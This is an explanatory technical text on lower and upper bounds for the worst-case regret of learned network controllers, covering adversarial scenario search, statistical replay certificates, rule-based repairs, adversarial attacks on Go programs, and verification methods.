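With windows of one chunk, the best request for the H chunk alone is the high bitrate, which earns 3 instead of 1, so the gap is 2. In the second window, the player makes the best choice, so the gap is 0. The gaps sum to 2 although the regret is zero, because the comparison leaves out the benefit of the extra video the player stored.

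*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) contains a formula that avoids this. Let V(s) be the highest return that any policy can still earn from state s. When the controller earns r and moves from s to s′, the gap for that step is

V(s) − [r + V(s′)].

These gaps add up to the regret for the whole run because each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next step. If the next state is random, the formula uses the expected value of V(s′). In the example, the gap for the H chunk is 4 − (1 + 3) = 0, which is correct. But computing V requires solving the full problem, which the windows were meant to avoid.

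For Pensieve, the error from leaving out the buffer's value can't be very large. An extra second in the buffer saves at most one second of stalling later, which is worth 4.3 points. If the buffer holds at most 60 seconds, as in the original Pensieve tests, the omission changes the gap for one window by at most about 260 points. A 48-chunk video has ten separate windows of up to five chunks, so the total error stays below about 2,700 points, compared with ReGuard's typical gap for Pensieve of around 69,000. If the windows overlap, however, adding up their gaps also counts the same chunks several times, which could inflate the total much more.

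Comparing controllers over a window can also hide mistakes. If the simulator snapshot for a comparison comes from Park's own run, the conventional rule inherits all the jobs that Park has already sent to slow servers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of that backlog the rule would have avoided.

The simplest solution is to let the reference run through the whole scenario with its own buffer or queues, even if it plans only K chunks ahead. Its return is then achievable in that scenario, so the difference between its return and the controller's is a lower bound on the controller's hindsight regret. A small K makes the reference weaker, but the bound still holds. ReGuard's comparison for Sage already works this way, since every algorithm keeps its own queue and history.

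### Replaying the scenario

As AdvNet's retests showed, a search that keeps the highest score tends to keep one that random variation has inflated. Suppose it tries 500 scenarios that all have a true gap of 0.20, and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will typically be about 0.35. An engineer who reported that number as a lower bound would be wrong, even if every run was done correctly.

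The remedy is to choose the scenario first, discard the scores that led to the choice, and rerun the scenario many times. Each rerun gives one difference between the reference's return and the controller's.

On Sage's scale, the average score per step always lies between −0.15 and 0.85, so the difference between two scores lies between −1 and 1. For n independent differences in this range, *Hoeffding's inequality* states that with 95% confidence the true mean is at least

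measured mean − 2·√(ln 20 / (2n)).

With 1,000 replays and a measured mean of 0.40, the margin is 0.077, so the gap is at least 0.32 per step. With 100 replays, the margin would be 0.245 and the certified gap would shrink to 0.15. Emulation runs in real time, so 1,000 replays of a 50-second scenario take about 14 hours on one set-up.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for differences that vary as widely as possible between −1 and 1. If they vary much less, an inequality that uses the measured variance gives a smaller margin. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for instance, the empirical Bernstein inequality reduces the margin for 1,000 replays from 0.077 to about 0.026.

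The reference must be chosen as carefully as the scenario. If three algorithms are equally good on average and an engineer uses whichever does best in each replay, the gap will be overstated. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per algorithm, the excess is about 0.04, and running more replays doesn't remove it. The engineer should pick one algorithm before the final replays begin.

Using the replays to choose a scenario also brings the selection bias back. If 25 candidates each get 1,000 fresh replays and the engineer reports the best, the error margin has to hold for all 25 at once, which raises it from 0.077 to 0.111. AdvNet reruns its top 25 candidates at the end, which reduces selection bias, but the winner's average from those reruns is still a biased estimate.

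Failed runs can also distort the result. ReGuard stops a comparison when the emulators drift apart, which may happen more often in some kinds of run than in others. A cautious approach is to count each failed replay as −1. If 20 of 1,000 replays fail and the rest average 0.40, the certified gap falls from 0.32 to 0.29.

ReGuard's solver observes the system while it sets the conditions, so when the controller is random, the solver can react to the controller's random choices in that run. For the player that requests the high bitrate with probability 1/4 on its last chunk, an opponent that sees the request before setting the bandwidth can cause a regret of 2 after a low request and 6 after a high one, an average of 3. The expected regret is only 3/2 in either fixed scenario. G* refers to fixed scenarios, so the replays have to use the recorded conditions without letting the solver react again.

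### What a certificate has to contain

A reader doesn't need to know how the search worked or how large ε and δ are to check a lower bound on G*. The certificate does have to include:

- **The scenario:** the outside conditions at every step, and the operator's constraints that they satisfy.
- **The controller:** its exact weights, its initial internal memory and the way it turns the network's output into an action.
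- **The reference:** one policy from the stated set Π, fixed before the final replays, and whether it uses future conditions.
- **The returns:** the results of both policies over the full horizon, under the same scoring formula. Both runs start from the same state, and each then keeps its own.
- **The replays:** if the runs are random, the number of fresh replays, which the engineer fixes in advance, the number that failed, and the lower confidence limit.
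- **The environment:** the version of the simulator or emulator, because the bound holds only for the system that produced the runs.

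## What does it show when a search finds nothing worse?

After a search exposes a fault, an engineer can repair the controller and search again. Hè and colleagues ran this cycle three times on each of their controllers, and by the end ReGuard's search found only small gaps. That could mean no very bad scenarios remain, or that the search misses them.

### Repairing a controller with rules

ReGuard corrects some of the controller's actions with rules, such as the bitrate cap for Pensieve, instead of retraining the controller. To learn these rules, it compares the controller's action with the reference's action in each risky state from runs with large gaps. It labels each state "back off", "push harder", or "leave the action alone". A rule-learning program then looks for short combinations of conditions that predict the label. The conditions are relative to normal traces, so "low throughput"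 might mean a value in the lowest tenth of the normal range.

One rule raises Sage's output by a small fixed step when packet loss is low but the average and maximum recent delivery rates are both in the lowest tenth. This counters the slow recovery that the search found. For Pensieve and Park, the rules exclude some bitrates or servers, and the system uses the remaining option that the neural network scores highest.

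In each round, ReGuard searches for bad scenarios for the protected controller, adds them to its data and learns all the rules again from scratch. The mean gap it found changed as follows:

| Controller | Before repair | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Normal traces, before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (log scale) | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
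| Park | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Park's gap shrank by more than 90%, even when measured from the higher starting figure of 43.5% in the discovery experiment. Pensieve's gap fell from 4.84 to 1.24 on a log scale, which makes it about 4,000 times smaller.

Hè and colleagues also tried retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios. Retraining changes weights that the network uses in every situation, so it can damage behaviour that was fine before. In the worst cases, retraining increased the gap on normal traces by 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and made it about 15 times as large for Sage. The first round of rules reduced the same gap by 19% for Pensieve, 36% for Park and 33% for Sage. The comparison is a little unfair to retraining for Sage, because the training data came from Sage's own runs in the difficult scenarios, which contain few examples of good behaviour.

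The rules also helped in scenarios from other search methods, though unevenly. For Pensieve, they removed 75% of the gap in randomly generated scenarios but only 22% in those from Indago.

### Why 3.8% is another lower bound

The 3.8% for Sage is the mean gap in the scenarios that the last search found. Like the original 63.8%, it is a lower bound on the worst-case gap. That gap could be larger by the search error, which nobody has measured for the repaired controller. The error may have grown, because the repair removed the failures that were easiest to find. Sage's scoring formula gives an upper bound, since two scores can't differ by more than 1 point per step, but that bound was the same before the repair.

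In the toy video player, a repair can change which scenario is worst. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that allows the high bitrate only when the buffer holds at least 7/3 seconds. The regret in HLH, previously the worst scenario, falls from 22/3 to 4. But the worst scenario is now HHL, with a regret of 14/3, so an engineer who only replayed HLH would underestimate the worst-case regret. A new hill climb from LLL finds HHL, and running all eight scenarios confirms that none is worse, though such an exhaustive check is impossible for Sage.

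A search may also have nothing to guide it. For example, a player might have a bug that appears only after one particular sequence of 30 bandwidths, each either high or low. Results from other sequences don't show how close they are to triggering the bug, so hill climbing can't use them to move towards it. If high and low bandwidths are equally likely, a random run triggers the bug about once in a billion tries.

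### Go programs that seemed to be repaired

The board game Go has a longer record of repairs and new attacks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that defeats KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. In the "cyclic attack", KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to defend it until the adversary captures it. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. One author learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

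Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and repair for nine rounds, and trained a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

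| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Program's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 visits |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 81% | 512 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 visits |

"Visits" measure how much the program searches ahead before each move. With 64 visits or more, KataGo already plays at a superhuman level.

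The nine rounds resemble ReGuard's cycle. In each round, the program trained partly against the latest adversary until the program's win rate stopped rising, and the adversary then trained against the improved program. The final program beat all eight earlier adversaries, but the ninth still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The ninth adversary had used about a quarter as much training compute as the program.

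In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did relatively badly against the program it was attacking. Someone who stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the repair had worked. But the ninth adversary also beat all the earlier versions of the program, even when they searched far ahead. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the adversaries in those rounds had got stuck during training, and that the programs were no more robust than the final one.

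The adversary with the 81% win rate shows the same problem. Tseng and colleagues trained it separately, without access to the intermediate programs, using less than 5% of the final program's training compute. It won only 4% of games when the program searched with 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. A test with this adversary alone would make the program look fairly safe at that level of search, but the ninth adversary still won often when the program used 16 times as many visits.

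In a game like Go, *exploitability* measures how much worse a program does against its strongest opponent than perfect play would. Tseng and colleagues describe adversaries as giving an empirical lower bound on exploitability, much as ReGuard's scenarios give one on regret. Their results are a reason to attack a repaired controller with a newly trained adversary from a different starting point, as well as with the search that guided the repair, though they don't show that ReGuard's repairs failed.

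An adversary's training settings can matter as much as its starting point. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defended reinforcement-learning agents against 432 versions of one attack, each with different settings. The set of versions in the strongest 5% differed greatly from one agent to the next. These attacks alter what an agent observes, whereas ReGuard changes the outside conditions. Still, solver settings that work well against the original Sage may work poorly against the repaired one.

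### Covering every scenario with a grid

A failed search can give an upper bound if something limits how bad the untested scenarios can be. One such limit is on how quickly regret can change. Suppose a scenario consists of several numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the distance between two scenarios is the largest difference in any of these numbers. If regret changes by at most K per unit of distance, then for any two scenarios e and e′

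R(e′) ≤ R(e) + K·distance(e, e′).

An engineer can divide the range of each number into ten equal parts and test the middle of every resulting cell. Every scenario is then within 0.05 of a tested one, so

G* ≤ largest regret found + 0.05K.

If each scenario has three numbers, testing every combination of ten values per number takes 1,000 runs. With 48 numbers, such as one bandwidth for each chunk of a Pensieve video, it takes 10^48 runs.

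An uneven grid needs fewer runs. A run with regret R proves that regret doesn't exceed U in any scenario within a distance of (U − R)/K. With U = 0.5 and K = 2, a run with a regret of 0.1 covers a radius of 0.2, while one with a regret of 0.4 covers only 0.05. The search can therefore concentrate on regions where the regret is close to U. The grid is still impractical in high dimensions. Even if every run covered a radius of 0.2, scenarios described by 48 numbers would require at least 10^19 runs.

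K is also hard to determine. The steepest change seen in tests is only a lower bound on K, so an estimate from runs can miss a steeper change, just as the search can miss a worse case. Proving a value for K usually requires a model of the environment. In a closed loop, K can also be very large because differences between runs build up. If the difference between two runs grows by 10% at each step, it is almost 100 times as large after 48 steps.

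For some controllers, no finite K exists. Suppose the original toy player streams a two-chunk video, the bandwidth can take any value from 1 to 3 Mbit/s, and the player rounds its measurement to the nearer of 1 and 3. The player requests the low bitrate for the second chunk if the first bandwidth is just below 2, and the high bitrate if it is just above 2. When the second bandwidth is 1, the low bitrate earns 1, while the high bitrate stalls for 1.5 seconds and earns −3. Moving the first bandwidth from just below 2 to just above it therefore makes the regret jump by 4, however small the change. Pensieve and Park choose from fixed lists of bitrates and servers, so their regret can jump in the same way.

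### Predicting the regret between tests

Bayesian optimisation replaces the fixed limit K with a statistical model of the untested scenarios. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to search for safety violations. If the search finds none, the method verifies the controller with high probability.

Their method calculates a safety margin for each scenario, which is positive if the run is safe. To bound regret instead, we can use the margin U − R(e), which is positive wherever the regret stays below U. A *Gaussian process* then predicts the margin in every untested scenario, along with a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The standard deviation is small near tested scenarios and larger elsewhere. The search repeats these steps:

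1. For every scenario, calculate a pessimistic margin, which is the prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation.
2. Find the scenario with the lowest pessimistic margin.
3. If this margin is positive, stop, because the method has verified the controller.
4. Otherwise, run the controller in that scenario. A negative result is a counterexample, and any other result improves the predictions.

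The multiple in step 1 determines how reliable the result is. For a single margin, Ghosh and colleagues use

B + 4σ·√(1 + ln(1/δ) + I),

where δ is the permitted probability of error, σ describes the measurement noise and I measures how much the runs so far have revealed. B limits how irregular the margin can be as a function of the scenario. If B and σ are correct and step 2 finds the true minimum, a verified controller is safe in every scenario with probability at least 1 − δ.

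All three conditions can fail. The engineer has to know B in advance, and its value is as hard to justify as K's. With σ = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and I = 10, assuming B = 2 gives a multiple of 2.75. If the true value of B is 10, the multiple should have been 10.75, so the method may verify a controller that fails. The tails of the noise must also be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Step 2 is itself a difficult search over all scenarios, although it doesn't require running the controller. Programs often start from many random points and improve each one locally, which doesn't guarantee finding the true minimum.

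An example by Ghosh and colleagues shows that a search can miss a violation when its model fits badly. The margin was the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65, for w between 0 and 10. Its minimum, at a sharp corner, is about −0.06, so a violation exists. With a single Gaussian process for the whole margin, the search failed to settle on the minimum in 5 of 15 trials. In one illustration, the true minimum lay outside the model's 95% band, and the search settled on a point with a positive margin. With separate models for the sine and cosine parts, the search found the minimum within about five steps in all 15 trials.

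The same remedy would help with regret measured against several references, because each reference can have its own model. But it wouldn't remove jumps that come from the controller itself.

Ghosh and colleagues also give a formula for how many runs are enough to get within a chosen distance of the true minimum. Halving that distance takes at least four times as many runs. In their experiments, they counted the counterexamples the method found but didn't measure how often it could verify a safe controller. In a braking example with 100 uncertain sensor readings, 250 guided runs found more crashes than 250 random ones.

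### What random samples can guarantee

Random sampling needs neither K nor B. If 3,000 independent runs produce no gap above g, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the distribution exceeds g. If the share were larger, the probability of seeing no such gap in 3,000 runs would be below 0.999^3000 ≈ 5%. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of variables, so 3,000 are enough whether a scenario contains three numbers or 48. This works because the claim allows a small share of scenarios to exceed g, and it doesn't limit by how much.

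Only independent samples count towards the 3,000. The scenarios that ReGuard tries don't, because each choice depends on earlier results.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines this kind of test with retraining. The program trains a controller on a small set of scenarios and then tests it on new random ones. If the controller breaks a safety rule or earns less than a promised return, the program adds the failed scenarios to the training set and trains again. When a test finds no failures, the program stops and certifies, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a failure.

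Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 ready-made policies for simulated walking robots from a public collection, checking only for unsafe states such as falls, and just six passed. They write that their own humanoid robot "never falls regardless of its initial state" and guarantees a return of 12,240. This claim is stronger than what they proved, because the certificate allows one failure in every 100 runs.

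Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. If an unsafe controller has a 1% chance of passing one test, and the program tests ten unsafe controllers, the chance that at least one passes is almost 10%. The proof by Curcio and colleagues covers only a single test. An engineer can correct for ten tests by allowing a 0.1% chance of error in each, which raises the number of consecutive passes a simple test requires from 459 to 688. Curcio and colleagues report using well over 1,000.

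*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) extends the approach to robot controllers trained in simulation and then used on real machines. The certificate covers the simulated distribution of scenarios, so it applies to the real machines only if that distribution matches real conditions.

Even a modest mismatch between the test and the real network can matter. Suppose the test makes each of 48 bandwidths high or low with equal probability, and 0.1% of scenarios are bad. Suppose also that each bandwidth on the real network is high with probability 60%. If the bad scenarios are the ones with the most high bandwidths, their share rises to about 4%. An adversary who can choose the scenario could pick a bad one every time.

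### Statistical guarantees against a limited adversary

A statistical guarantee can still hold if an adversary can make only limited changes. In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mu, Marcolino and colleagues consider an adversary who can alter a controller's observations by a limited total amount over a run. They protect the controller by adding random noise to every observation, so an attack that is small compared with the noise changes the probabilities of different runs only slightly.

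Suppose a noisy controller succeeds in 95% of its runs without an attack. Earlier work by Kumar, Levine and Feizi implies that it still succeeds in at least 87% of runs under any attack whose total change is at most half the standard deviation of the noise. This includes attacks that react to what happened earlier in the run.

Mu and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the average return directly. They sample noisy runs without an attack, then solve an optimisation problem to find how low the average could fall if an attack changed the probabilities of these runs as much as the limit allows. They use a larger set of new runs and Hoeffding's inequality to account for sampling error.

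The guarantee applies to the controller with added noise, which may perform worse than the original. It covers changes to observations and, in another version, to actions, but not a real drop in bandwidth from 150 to 5 Mbit/s. It bounds the return but not the regret.

Other recent statistical methods address single decisions. For example, PT-LiRPA (Marzari et al., 2025) bounds the probability of an unsafe action within a range of inputs without assuming a particular kind of noise.

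### When the two bounds meet

Some solvers search for bad cases and prove upper bounds at the same time. The original toy player, whose worst-case gap is known to be exactly 22/3, shows how. No chunk adds more than 10/3 to its regret, so the solver starts with an upper bound of 10. Its lower bound is the regret in HLH, 22/3. The solver now splits the scenarios one bandwidth at a time:

| Stage | Largest regret found | Upper bound on all scenarios |
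|---|---|---|
| Before splitting | 22/3 | 10 |
| After fixing the first bandwidth | 22/3 | 26/3 |
| After fixing the second | 22/3 | 26/3 |
| After fixing the third | 22/3 | 22/3 |

If the first bandwidth is low, the first chunk adds no regret and the other two add at most 20/3. This is less than 22/3, so the solver can discard all four scenarios that begin with L without running them. It can also discard those that begin with HH, where the regret is at most 2 + 0 + 10/3 = 16/3. Only HLL and HLH remain, and HLH is the worse of the two. The upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret are now equal, so no further search could find a larger regret.

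A solver that runs out of time still gives useful bounds. If it stops after the first split, for instance, it has proved that G* lies between 22/3 and 26/3. Solvers for mixed-integer programs, such as those behind MetaOpt's bin-packing result, routinely report both bounds, but they need a model to calculate the upper one. For Sage, ReGuard raises the lower bound without lowering the upper bound.

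The bounds can also meet in a problem with infinitely many scenarios. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a system whose state is a single number x. It starts at zero and changes according to

x′ = a·x + u + w,

where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The number a is constant but unknown, and lies between −Δ and Δ. The goal is to keep the largest distance of x from zero as small as possible. Ho proved that the best guarantee any controller can give is exactly 1 + Δ.

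The lower bound comes from an attack that works against every controller. Take Δ = 3, and suppose the controller's first two actions are zero:

1. The adversary sets w = 1, so x moves from 0 to 1. Because x was zero, this step reveals nothing about a.
2. The controller still can't tell whether a is positive or negative. The adversary chooses a = 3 and w = 1, so x becomes 3·1 + 0 + 1 = 4.

If the second action is not zero, the adversary chooses the sign of a so that a·x pushes in the same direction as the action. A nonzero first action doesn't help either, because the adversary can choose w to push x further from zero. The state therefore always reaches a distance of at least 4.

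The matching upper bound comes from a simple controller. It keeps track of the interval of values of a that fit the data so far, takes the midpoint m and chooses u = −m·x. Its estimate is off by at most half the length L of the interval, so the next state is at most

L·|x|/2 + 1

from zero. Large states reveal more about a, which shortens the interval. Ho proved that L·|x| never exceeds 2Δ, so x never gets further than 1 + Δ from zero.

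In the attack above, the jump to 4 leaves a = 3 as the only possible value. The controller can cancel a·x exactly from then on, so x stays within 1 of zero. The adversary could instead choose a = 2, which makes the second state 3 and leaves any value of a between 2 and 3 possible. The controller uses 2.5, so the next state is at most 0.5·3 + 1 = 2.5 from zero.

Ho's lower bound applies to neural networks too. If a search drove a neural controller for this system to a distance of 5 from zero with Δ = 3, the controller's worst case would be at least 1 further out than the best possible. If the search never got beyond 4, the controller might be optimal, but showing this would require a proof for that network. No one yet knows whether similarly exact results hold for systems with more than one state variable.
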